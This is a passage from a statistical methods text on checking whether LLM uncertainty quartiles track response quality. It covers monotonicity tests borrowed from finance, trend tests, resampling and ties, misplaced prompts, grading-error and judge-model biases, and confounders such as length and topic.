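A failed check on a few hundred prompts is therefore weak evidence against the uncertainty estimates unless the reversal is large compared with its standard error. Comparing only Q1 with Q4 is a more powerful test, but it tests a weaker claim, because Q1 can have better responses than Q4 even when the middle quartiles are out of order.

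### A test from finance

Finance researchers have the same problem. They sort stocks into groups, often ten, by a characteristic such as company size, and ask whether average returns rise or fall steadily across the groups. The usual test compared only the top and bottom groups. Patton and Timmermann (2010, *Monotonicity in asset returns*) proposed a test that uses all the groups.

Let $\mu_i$ be the expected return of group $i$ and let $\Delta_i = \mu_i - \mu_{i-1}$ be the step up from the group before it. The null hypothesis is that returns are flat or falling, so that no step is positive. The alternative is that every step is positive. If the smallest step is positive, all the others must be too, so the test statistic is the smallest estimated step:

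$$J = \min_i \hat\Delta_i.$$

Standard tables don't show how large $J$ must be to count as significant, because the answer depends on how the groups' returns vary together. Patton and Timmermann find it with a bootstrap:

1. Draw months at random from the data, with replacement, until the new dataset is as long as the original. Use the same months for every group, so that a market crash affects all the groups at once. Draw the months in blocks, because returns in neighbouring months may be related.
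2. Calculate the steps in the new dataset and subtract the original steps. This imitates a world in which every group has the same expected return.
3. Record the smallest of these adjusted steps.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the smallest adjusted step is larger than $J$.

To apply the test to uncertainty quartiles, a researcher defines each step as the fall in quality from one quartile to the next, $\bar q_i - \bar q_{i+1}$. In practice, the researcher then divides each step by its standard error so that the noisiest groups don't dominate the result.

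The test and the simple comparison of top and bottom often disagree. The table shows returns in per cent per month. Beta measures how strongly a stock moves with the market, and theory predicts that stocks with a higher beta earn more.

| Sorted by | Period | Top minus bottom | p-value, top against bottom | p-value, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks: beta | 1963–2001 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
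| Treasury bills: time to maturity | 1964–2001 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.95 |
| Stocks: return over the past year | 1963–2006 | 1.47 | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
| Stocks: return over the past month | 1963–2006 | −0.46 | 0.009 | 0.26 |

Treasury bills with longer maturities generally earned more, but ten-month bills earned less than nine-month ones. Stocks that had done best over the past year beat those that had done worst by a wide margin, but returns fell by 0.10 between the fourth and fifth groups, a drop that may have been noise. In data going back to the 1920s, returns rose at every step, and the p-value for the full pattern was 0.002. The last row tests for a falling pattern, which also became significant in the longer data (p = 0.012).

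The result for beta is stranger, because the test found significant evidence that returns rise throughout even though they fell at five of the nine steps. The test compares the largest drop in the data with the drops expected when all the groups are equal, and nine noisy steps are then likely to include at least one large drop. The drops in the data were small by comparison, so the test rejected the null hypothesis of a flat or falling pattern.

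Patton and Timmermann also ran simulations with ten groups and 966 months of returns. When the true return rose by 0.05 points at every step, their test detected the pattern 47% of the time, and comparing the top and bottom groups gave a significant result 59% of the time. When returns zigzagged upwards in larger steps, comparing the top and bottom groups gave a significant result 77% of the time, and their test almost never did.

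An older approach makes a steady rise the null hypothesis and looks for evidence against it. Noisy data make this hypothesis harder to reject, even when it is false. For stocks sorted by dividend yield, which had little relation to returns, this kind of test gave a p-value of 0.81 and so failed to reject a steady rise. Likewise, finding no statistically significant reversal among the quartiles doesn't establish that response quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises.

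### What the test takes for granted

*Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns* (Romano and Wolf, 2013) also argues that comparing the top and bottom groups is not enough to establish a monotonic trend. In its example, five groups have expected returns of 1.0, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. With enough data, the difference between the first and last groups will be significant, although returns drop sharply from the second group to the third.

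But they object that Patton and Timmermann's test assumes the pattern is monotone, which is what it is supposed to establish. Its null hypothesis includes only flat and falling patterns, and its alternative includes only patterns that rise at every step, so the five returns above fit neither. If a pattern is monotone, the test can show which way it runs, but it can't reliably show whether the pattern is monotone.

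The problem is worst when the true pattern rises steeply everywhere except for one flat step. The bootstrap simulates data in which every true step is zero. The smallest of several such steps is usually well below zero, so the threshold for significance is low. In the real data only the flat step is in doubt, and it easily exceeds that threshold. For $N$ uncorrelated steps and a significance level of $\alpha$, Romano and Wolf show that the chance of a false result can reach $\alpha^{1/N}$. At the 5% level this is 72% for nine steps, and it approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. In their simulations with nine rising steps and one flat step, the test wrongly indicated a steady rise up to about 70% of the time. Even when half of the steps fell slightly, it did so up to 15% of the time.

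If the four quartile means are equally precise and the uncertainty measure is useless, the means fall in perfect order 4.2% of the time. Because this is below 5%, Patton and Timmermann's test at the 5% level is almost the same as the quartile check, except that the test also allows a very small reversal. Suppose that Q1 is much better than Q2, Q3 is much better than Q4, and Q2 and Q3 are equal in true quality. The outcome then depends only on which of the two middle means is higher in the sample, so both the check and the test pass about half the time. The formula would give 37%, but it assumes that the steps are uncorrelated. Neighbouring steps are negatively correlated because they share a mean. If the Q2 mean is high by chance, the first step is smaller and the second is larger.

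Romano and Wolf propose safer tests. They recommend the one they call conservative, which assumes the worst case, where one step is zero and all the others are very large. In large samples, this test requires every step, divided by its standard error, to exceed 1.645, the usual cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Their second test uses the data to rule out implausibly large steps, which makes the worst case less extreme. The two performed almost identically in simulations, and the conservative test is easier to run.

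Patton and Timmermann compared the tests on stocks sorted into five groups by their return over the past month. Among medium-sized companies, later returns fell from each group to the next, and the smallest drop was 1.33 standard errors. The cutoff was 0.13 for their test and 1.67 for the conservative one, so only their test detected a steady fall. Among small companies, the smallest drop was 2.02 standard errors, and both tests detected a steady fall.

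Two of the models in Zeng and colleagues' experiment with TokenProbe also have different results under the conservative rule. Qwen-4B passes because its three steps in accuracy are 4.7, 2.9 and 2.5 standard errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fails because its last step is only 0.4 standard errors. Its accuracies are in perfect order, but they don't establish that accuracy differs between the two most certain quarters.

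This safety reduces the test's power. In the earlier example with true steps of 0.03, the conservative test would almost never succeed with 100 prompts per quartile, and would succeed only about 5% of the time with 400. Using fewer groups helps, if the number is fixed in advance. In one of Romano and Wolf's simulations, replacing ten steps with five steps of twice the size raised the power from just under 5% to nearly 100%.

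Romano and Wolf recommend Patton and Timmermann's test only when the researcher already knows that the pattern is monotone. Researchers can rarely assume this safely for uncertainty measures, because of the open-ended prompts and confident errors described earlier.

Researchers who don't need a strict fall could decide in advance to tolerate small rises between neighbouring quartiles, for example those of less than 0.02. They would then add 0.02 to each observed fall before dividing by its standard error, and apply the same cutoff of 1.645. A pass would support the claim that quality never rises by as much as 0.02 from one quartile to the next.

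### Resampling prompts and handling ties

Romano and Wolf keep each month's returns together when they resample, because the groups' returns in that month are related. Here, the unit to keep together is the prompt, with its uncertainty and the grades of all its responses. If several prompts ask about the same document, the unit should be the document.

Treating every response as independent makes the results look much more precise than they are. Suppose 100 prompts in a quartile have five graded responses each. The prompts' average qualities have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the responses to a single prompt have one of 0.15. The correct standard error of the quartile mean is

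$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2 + 0.15^2/5}{100}} = 0.021.$$

Treating the 500 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.011. Adding prompts reduces the standard error more than adding responses per prompt. With one response per prompt, the standard error is 0.025. Collecting four more responses per prompt barely reduces it, while doubling the number of prompts would reduce it to 0.018.

The researcher should sort the prompts again and recompute the quartiles in each resample, because the original boundaries were also estimates. To test only whether the measure is useless, a simpler method is to shuffle the uncertainty scores among the prompts many times, keeping each prompt's grades together, and count how often the shuffled data show a trend at least as strong as the one in the real data.

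Ties are a bigger problem for prompts than for stocks. With five samples per prompt, according to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), semantic entropy runs from 0 when all the answers agree to 2.32 bits when they all differ. If the entropy is calculated by grouping the answers that agree and counting each group, it can take only seven values, because the group sizes can add up to five in only seven ways.

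Suppose 40% of prompts tie at the lowest uncertainty and have an average quality of 0.80, while the next prompts average 0.70. If we split the tied prompts at random between Q1 and Q2, Q1 contains only tied prompts and its expected quality is 0.80. Q2 contains 60% tied prompts and 40% others, so its expected quality is 0.76. The expected difference between the quartiles is therefore 0.04, although the two groups of prompts differ by 0.10.

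Larger ties can make the check meaningless. If 79% of the questions tie at an entropy of 0, as in Liu's experiment, Q1, Q2 and Q3 contain only tied questions, so their order by quality is random. Even if Q4 were clearly worse, the measure would pass only about 1 time in 6. It would be better to compare the groups that the scores form, such as prompts with one meaning, two meanings, and three or more, even though their sizes differ.

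### Trend tests

Trend tests ask whether quality tends to fall as uncertainty rises, without requiring a fall at every step. The linear trend test, which Wang and Gustafson (2014), in *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal Exposure Variable*, trace to work by William Cochran and Peter Armitage in the 1950s, gives each group a weight that depends on its position. For quartiles the test statistic is

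$$L = 3\bar q_1 + \bar q_2 - \bar q_3 - 3\bar q_4,$$

divided by its standard error. $L$ is positive when the straight line that best fits the four means slopes downwards. In the example with steps of 0.03 and 100 prompts per quartile, the test detects the fall about 77% of the time, compared with 72% for Q1 against Q4, because it also uses the middle quartiles.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test uses ranks instead of means. It takes every pair of responses from different quartiles and counts how often the response from the more certain quartile has the higher quality score, with a tie counting as half. Four quartiles of 100 responses give 60,000 such pairs. If uncertainty is unrelated to quality, the expected count is 30,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,300. Spearman's rank correlation does not use quartiles. It ranks all the prompts by uncertainty and by quality and calculates the correlation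 between the two sets of ranks, with tied prompts sharing their average rank.

Rank tests can disagree with the quartile means when failures are rare but severe. Suppose all responses to low-uncertainty prompts score 0.75, while 90% of responses to high-uncertainty prompts score 0.80 and the other 10% score 0. The high-uncertainty prompts have a lower mean (0.72 against 0.75), but a randomly chosen response to one of them scores higher than a response to a low-uncertainty prompt 90% of the time. Both rank tests would indicate that quality rises with uncertainty. The means are the better guide for a doctor looking for dangerous replies, who cares about the failures.

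The table shows how many prompts per quartile each method needs for an 80% chance of success in the running example, where quality falls by 0.03 per step and the standard deviation is 0.25. The first two tests are two-sided at the 5% level, and the last two require every step to pass a one-sided test at that level.

| Method | Prompts per quartile | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 110 | Quality tends to fall |
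| Q1 against Q4 | 120 | The extremes differ |
| Perfect order of the means | 310 | The measure is probably not useless |
| Every step, with a tolerance of 0.02 | 490 | No step rises by 0.02 or more |
| Every step, with no tolerance | 1,360 | Quality falls at every step |

None of the first three methods can rule out a true pattern that changes direction. For example, a linear trend test would find a rise in Romano and Wolf's five returns despite the drop after the second group. With a few hundred prompts, it is sensible to test for a trend and publish the four means with their standard errors, without claiming that quality falls steadily.

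### Prompts in the wrong quartile

The calculations so far assume that each prompt is in the correct quartile. But researchers usually estimate uncertainty from a few sampled responses, and another batch could give a different estimate. If a model gives the same answer to a prompt 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and the model will look completely certain.

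Small samples also bias the estimate, because they miss some of the meanings the model could produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared semantic entropy from 10 samples with a more accurate estimate from 100. The smaller samples gave values that were too low on average. Depending on the model, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68 on a set of general questions and between 1.64 and 2.04 on biomedical questions, some of which have many acceptable answers. Adjusting for the missing meanings, with a method adapted from ecology for estimating the number of unseen species, reduced the error on the biomedical questions to between 0.69 and 0.83. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another estimator for small samples.

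The bias wouldn't affect the quartile check if it lowered every estimate without changing the order of the prompts. Random error does change the order, moving some good prompts into the uncertain quartiles and some bad ones into the certain quartiles, so the quartile means move closer together. Epidemiologists see this effect in diet studies, where people misreport what they eat. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, explain that purely random error in one explanatory variable flattens a linear relationship and makes it harder to detect.

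They also describe how to use repeated measurements to estimate the effect of measurement error. For prompts, the researcher would calculate uncertainty twice, from separate batches of samples, and find the correlation $r$ between the two sets of estimates. If the errors are random and the relationship is roughly linear, the differences between quartile means shrink to about $\sqrt r$ times their true size. A correlation of 0.5 would shrink differences of 0.03 to 0.021. This reduces power as much as losing half the prompts would. With 100 prompts per quartile, the chance of a perfect order drops from 46% to 30%.

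Random error usually can't reverse a trend. *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994) shows that the direction is preserved if the average measured value rises with the true value, the outcome itself moves steadily in one direction, and the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Wang and Gustafson prove that putting items in the wrong groups never increases the power of a general test for any difference between groups, provided that outcomes vary equally within each group. A linear trend test can occasionally gain power, mostly when errors make groups of very unequal size more equal. It never did so in their simulations with equal groups, the closest match to quartiles, although they constructed one example by hand in which it would.

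Keogh and White warn that errors related to the outcome can bias the result in either direction. With language models, this happens when a researcher grades one of the responses used to estimate the uncertainty. Suppose every prompt has a 90% chance of a right answer, and the researcher draws ten responses to each and grades the first. All ten are right for 35% of the prompts, which therefore look certain. The first response is right for all of these prompts but only 85% of the others, so the measure appears to predict accuracy even though every prompt is equally hard. If the researcher grades a fresh response instead, both groups have an accuracy of 90%.

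The number of samples needed depends on the prompts, but a study of difficulty labels gives some idea. Developers who train models on mathematics problems often sample several responses to each problem and label it hard if few are right. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested whether such labels are repeatable, using 1,023 problems and a small Qwen model. They labelled a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time, which was true of 292 problems (29%). They then compared two independent labellings by the same model. The overlap is the number of problems labelled hard both times divided by the number labelled hard at least once. The last column converts it to the share of hard problems that would be labelled hard again.

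| Responses per problem | Overlap | Labelled hard again |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84% |
| 32 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95% |

The overlaps for 32 and 128 responses are measurements, and the others are estimates from a statistical model of the sampling. Chakma and colleagues tested that model by recording predictions for 40 and 64 responses before collecting the data. The predicted overlaps were 0.81 and 0.84, and the measured overlaps were 0.85 and 0.87. An overlap of 0.95 would take a projected 2,111 responses per problem.

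Most of the disagreement involved problems close to the 10% cutoff. Q2 and Q3 each have two cutoffs, while Q1 and Q4 have one, so the middle quartiles probably contain more misplaced prompts. Chakma and colleagues also found that pooling samples works better than combining several rough labels. With 128 responses per problem, a single estimate from all of them gave an overlap of 0.88. Splitting them into four batches of 32, and calling a problem hard only if it was hard in every batch, gave 0.79.

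Unstable labels had little effect on training. In one experiment, Chakma and colleagues removed the 218 problems that all five training runs had flagged as hard, and in another they removed the 404 that at least one run had flagged. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new problems. Quartile means may also change little when prompts near a boundary are put in the wrong quartile, because a prompt that barely crosses a boundary is likely to have about the same quality as its new neighbours. These mistakes matter more to someone who acts on individual prompts, such as a doctor who reads only the replies in Q4.

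## Confounders and biased quality scores

Putting prompts in the wrong quartile usually makes the quality differences between quartiles look smaller. Errors in the quality scores can be worse, because they can create a difference that doesn't exist or reverse a real one. The same can happen when a confounder, such as topic or response length, affects both uncertainty and measured quality.

### How grading errors change the quartile means

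Let $q_i$ be the true quality of response $i$ and $e_i$ the grading error, so that the measured quality is $\hat q_i = q_i + e_i$. The measured mean of quartile $k$ is then

$$\bar{\hat q}_k = \bar q_k + \bar e_k,$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the mean true quality and $\bar e_k$ is the mean error. A grader who gives every response 0.05 too much raises all four means by 0.05, which doesn't affect the check. Errors that average zero in every quartile only add noise, and grading more prompts reduces it.

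Scoring errors that vary with uncertainty distort the differences in measured quality between quartiles. Suppose true quality is 0.70 in every quartile, but the mean scoring error is 0.06 in Q1, 0.02 in Q2, −0.02 in Q3 and −0.06 in Q4. The measured means are then 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.64, so the uncertainty measure passes the test even though it doesn't predict quality. Grading more prompts only makes the false pattern look more certain.

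When grades are either right or wrong, even random grading errors shrink the accuracy gaps between quartiles. If a grader reverses a random 10% of verdicts and the true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is $0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a$. Quartile accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% become 74%, 66%, 58% and 50%. The quartiles stay in the same order, but the gaps between them are a fifth smaller.

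AUROC shrinks in a similar way. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect of grading errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty scores. Let $r$ be the share of responses marked right that really are right, and $w$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Their equation simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (r + w - 1)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5).$$

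With $r = 0.95$ and $w = 0.85$, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The paper's main text calls the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased", which is true only in the sense that random errors favour no uncertainty measure over another, because they still move the values towards 0.5.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for a grader who reverses a random share $p$ of verdicts: $\text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$. The two formulas agree when half of the responses are right. When 90% are right and the grader reverses 10% of verdicts, half of the responses marked wrong are actually right, and an AUROC of 0.80 drops to about 0.65. The quartile check has a small advantage here because the gaps between quartile means shrink by only a fifth.

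A judge's errors can also depend on the true quality of the response. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) compared three judge models with human ratings of responses to questions about images, on a scale from 1 to 5. All three scored bad responses too high and excellent ones too low. Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, gave an average of 2.98 to responses that people rated 1 and 3.96 to those they rated 5, so a four-point difference shrank to about one. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 2.2 points. Some of this compression may come from the human ratings, since only one person rated each response and some of the 1s and 5s were probably mistakes. A judge that compresses scores this way will usually keep the quartiles in order, but the smaller gaps between them are harder to detect.

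### Length affects both scores

Santilli and colleagues found grading errors that favour some uncertainty measures. They tested eight measures with seven ways of grading answers, on four sets of factual questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Some graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, some compare numerical representations of the two texts, and some are judge models. When the researchers changed only the grader and recalculated the AUROC of every measure, the ranking of the measures changed.

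Length was at least part of the cause. Measures based on a response's probability tend to rate longer responses as more uncertain, and word overlap often penalises length as well. Suppose a question's reference answer is "Canberra". The response "Canberra" gets a perfect score. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, but only one of its six words matches, so its precision is 1/6. The usual overlap score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2/7, or about 0.29. A grader with the common cutoff of 0.5 marks this correct answer wrong. Because the longer answer also has a lower probability, the uncertainty measure appears to have detected an error.

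Santilli and colleagues also used response length as an uncertainty measure. It was competitive with the other measures when the grader used word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when the grader was a judge model. Length bias can also make a measure look worse than it is, if the measure gives longer responses lower uncertainty and the grader penalises length.

To find out which graders to trust, the researchers collected four human labels for each of 450 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Annotators judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference, ignoring their own knowledge of the subject. The judge models' scores matched the human labels best. Those scores didn't depend on length and needed no carefully tuned cutoff, whereas the best cutoff for word overlap varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were.

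The next best grader checked whether the answer contained every word of the reference. This removes the penalty for length but is easy to exploit, because "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne" would get full marks. This grader, the prompted Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the smaller model trained to check factual consistency also ranked the uncertainty measures more consistently than the other graders did.

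Answer length may still be partly a real signal of uncertainty, since a model may write more when it is unsure of an answer. When Ielanskyi and colleagues graded answers with an average of several judge models, length was among the three best uncertainty measures on 31% of their question sets. Santilli and colleagues studied only questions with a single short answer, so their result doesn't establish how much length matters for summaries or advice.

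Other confounders are harder to spot than length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have the same effect, since unusual wording is less probable and shares fewer words with the reference. When a model states its confidence in words and a judge model grades the response, writing style could influence both the stated confidence and the grade.

### Reward models that favour unfamiliar text

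Grading errors can be large enough to reverse the result of the check. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four judge models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. The translations were professional, so differences in average score between languages should mostly be grading error. The judge models' averages ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi on a five-point scale. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward was −0.81.

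The researchers then measured how surprising each response was to the language model underlying each reward model, by adding up the negative log probabilities of the response's tokens. More surprising responses tended to get higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 23 languages and 0.50 across individual responses. A quartile check that used surprise as the uncertainty estimate and reward as the quality score would probably show the reverse of the expected pattern, with the highest average reward in Q4, the most uncertain quartile.

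Both correlations pool all four reward models and four types of task. The correlation across languages ranged from −0.66 to 0.86 when calculated separately for each model and task, with an average of 0.38. Within individual languages, all four models on average still gave higher scores to more surprising responses in reasoning and safety tasks, but three of the four gave them lower scores in chat. The same uncertainty scores and reward model could therefore pass a quartile check on English chat but fail one on multilingual chat.

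This is the uncertainty of the model that reads the response, whereas most of the measures described so far concern the model that writes it, so the result is most relevant when the two models are the same or closely related. The result also depends on summing the surprise over the whole response. Under one of the models, the total for Hebrew was 2.6 times the total for English, but the average per token was almost the same (34.0 and 33.5) because the model splits Hebrew text into more tokens.

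The usual test of a reward model doesn't reveal this bias. Researchers check how often the model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score, and since both responses are in the same language, both get the same bonus. On safety prompts, one reward model scored the better response higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single cutoff for an acceptable score, 23% of the English responses passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did.

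### When topics differ

A confounder can make average quality fall steadily across uncertainty quartiles even if every grade is correct. Suppose a chatbot's replies have an average quality of 0.9 on topic A and 0.5 on topic B. The uncertainty measure doesn't predict quality within either topic, but it tends to be higher for topic B.

| Quartile | Share of topic A | Share of topic B | Mean quality |
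|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 90% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Q2 | 70% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Q3 | 30% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Q4 | 10% | 90% | 0.54 |

The measure passes easily. It would pass even if quality rose with uncertainty within both topics. If quality rose by 0.02 from each quartile to the next within each topic, the overall means would still fall, at 0.86, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

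Whether this matters depends on how people will use the scores. A doctor who can read only a quarter of the replies will find worse ones in Q4 than in a random sample (an average of 0.54 against 0.70), so the measure predicts quality on this mix of topics. But a doctor who knows the topics doesn't need the measure, because randomly chosen replies on topic B are slightly worse still, averaging 0.50.

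The prediction also fails if the mix of prompts changes. In a clinic that deals only with topic B, all four quartiles would have a mean of 0.50. If the chatbot started handling open-ended prompts, which can have high uncertainty and good responses, Q4 could become one of the better groups.

### Differences between prompts and between responses

The prompt can be a confounder when a measure scores individual responses. Some prompts are easy and get good, confident responses every time, so a quartile check on responses to many prompts may only show that the measure separates easy prompts from hard ones. That is enough for choosing which replies a doctor should read, but picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires a measure that can tell those responses apart by quality.

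Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far apart these two abilities can be. The study tested judge scores instead of uncertainty scores, but the same separation applies to both. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores. Each score splits into two parts,

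$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i},$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average score for prompt $x$ and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is how far response $i$ is above or below that average.

The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but it fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Choosing the response with the highest score achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

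Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate comparison of response pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

Landesberg repeated the analysis with five judge models on 500 prompts, and the correlation was lower within prompts for all five. The strongest, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, while Llama 3.3 had 0.31 and 0.23. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar responses apart. Similarly, a batch of impossible prompts could make an uncertainty measure pass the quartile check even if it is no use on ordinary prompts.

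A researcher can test an uncertainty measure within prompts by generating four responses to each prompt and ranking them by uncertainty. The least uncertain response to every prompt goes in the first group, the next in the second group, and so on. Each group then contains one response to every prompt, so the groups can't differ in topic or difficulty, though they can still differ in response length. This test doesn't work for semantic entropy, which gives all four responses to a prompt the same score.

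### Quartiles within topics and lengths

The simplest way to protect against a known confounder is to sort the prompts separately at each of its levels. In the example with two topics, the researcher would sort each topic's prompts by uncertainty and cut them into quarters. The lowest quarters from both topics would form the new Q1, and the other quartiles would be formed the same way. Every quartile would then have the same mix of topics. The four means would all be 0.70, so the uncertainty measure would no longer appear to work.

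Combining the matching quartiles across bands also preserves the sample size. Splitting 1,000 prompts by five topics and three length ranges gives 15 bands, with an average of 67 prompts each. Checking each band separately would leave only about 17 prompts per quartile, far too few to show a trend, while the combined quartiles would still have about 250 each. But the combined result is an average, so it can hide a band in which the measure fails.

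Some researchers set the quartile cutoffs once for the whole dataset and then compare groups within each quartile, which can leave some groups with almost no responses in a quartile. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether judge models still favour their own responses when other models' responses are equally predictable to them. In the most predictable quartile, the bias remained on a coding benchmark (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no favouritism) and almost disappeared on a health benchmark (1.03). The study could not get reliable results for the less predictable quartiles because the judges' own responses rarely fell there.

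Separate cutoffs for each band avoid empty cells, but the quartiles then rank prompts only against others in the same band. In an easy topic, even the Q4 prompts may have lower uncertainty than most of the dataset. A researcher who plans to use a single cutoff in practice should therefore also report quartiles for the whole dataset.

Sorting within bands removes only recorded confounders, and it relies on correct labels. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. Wide bands also leave some confounding, because responses still vary in length within a band.

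### A grader from another model family

Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models but warn against using the same model to grade responses and to estimate uncertainty. Its grading errors could then correlate with its uncertainty scores, which would make the uncertainty measure look better than it is. They expect the low error rate to limit this bias.

Later work suggests one way this could happen. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of responses. No model judged its own responses, but judges still favoured their own family. On average, a family's responses got 6.7 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges.

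Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with a typical token probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a weaker pattern for a judge comparing answers in different languages, with correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between how surprising an answer was and how much the judge preferred it.

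A judge's preference for predictable responses matters most when the uncertainty measure is based on the probability of a response. If one Qwen model writes the responses and another grades them, the judge may give low-uncertainty responses higher scores because they are predictable. In the error formula, this would make $\bar e_k$ fall from Q1 to Q4. The researcher should repeat the grading with a judge from another model family and compare the two sets of quartile means. If the scores fall much less from Q1 to Q4 with the second judge, part of the original pattern probably came from the first judge's preferences.

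Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, because they may share the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of 5 to 17 judge models. The majority verdict disagreed with the reference label for 34% of items from Chatbot Arena and 23% from a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Some of the Chatbot Arena disagreements may reflect differences in taste, but the exam questions have correct answers. Ba and colleagues say many judges can be wrong together because their training data overlaps and they prefer similar styles.

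Their own method uses the judges' behavior to estimate which verdicts are unreliable, for example by checking whether a verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Across five benchmarks, the half of verdicts with the lowest estimated risk still had an average error rate of 15%, compared with 27% for all verdicts.

To reduce random error, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating a measure's AUROC separately with each judge and averaging the results. They found that four judges roughly halve the random variation in the estimate. Averaging across judges also works for quartile means. They also recommend using, where possible, tasks that a computer can check exactly, such as programming and mathematics, which need no judge.

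As with the number of groups, researchers should choose the graders in advance. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the grader that made each uncertainty measure look best, to show how much a later choice can distort a comparison. The probability of the least likely token in a response was among the three best measures on 12.5% of question sets with averaged judges, and on 50% with the most favourable grader.

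### Human labels from every quartile

A researcher can use human labels to estimate the grading error directly. The researcher draws a random sample of responses from each quartile and asks people to grade them without seeing the uncertainty scores or the judge's grades. In quartile $k$, the average of the judge's grade minus the human grade is an estimate of $\bar e_k$, and subtracting it from the measured mean gives a corrected mean. The sample must include all four quartiles because checking the judge only on easy prompts could miss errors that appear when uncertainty is high.

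The precision of the correction depends on how many responses people label. Suppose the differences between the judge's and the human graders' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and people label 100 responses per quartile. Each quartile's correction then has a standard error of 0.03, and the difference between the Q1 and Q4 corrections has a standard error of 0.042. The researcher would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 in the judge's bias between the two quartiles. Detecting a difference of 0.06 with the same probability would take 400 labels per quartile, or 1,600 in all.

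People also disagree. Awuni and colleagues collected human verdicts on 400 pairs of responses, and the two annotators whose work they kept gave the same verdict on only 266. If these disagreements are random, using several raters per response will reduce the noise. Kumar and colleagues found that one judge model exactly matched single-person ratings 32% of the time on a mixed set of tasks, and matched ratings averaged over at least three people 81% of the time on image captions. Captions are also a simpler task, so averaging probably explains only part of the difference.

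### Adjusting for difficulty

Hard prompts tend to have higher uncertainty and worse responses, but controlling for difficulty as a confounder can make a good measure look useless, because difficulty is often what the measure is supposed to detect. Suppose a model has success rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% on four equal groups of prompts, and an uncertainty measure sorts the prompts into exactly those groups. The measure passes the ordinary quartile check, with large gaps in quality between quartiles. But if the researcher first divides the prompts into bands by the model's success rate, all the prompts within a band have the same expected quality. The quartile means within each band then differ only by noise, even though the measure sorted the prompts perfectly.

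Adjusting for length can remove part of the signal in the same way. In the Qwen-4B results, average response length fell from 10,555 to 4,524 tokens as accuracy rose, so TokenProbe may only reflect length. But hard problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so comparing responses of similar length would hide some of the difficulty that TokenProbe may be detecting. Reporting results both with and without the adjustment would be reasonable. If the fall in accuracy disappears among responses of similar length, TokenProbe adds little to a token count, even if both reflect difficulty.

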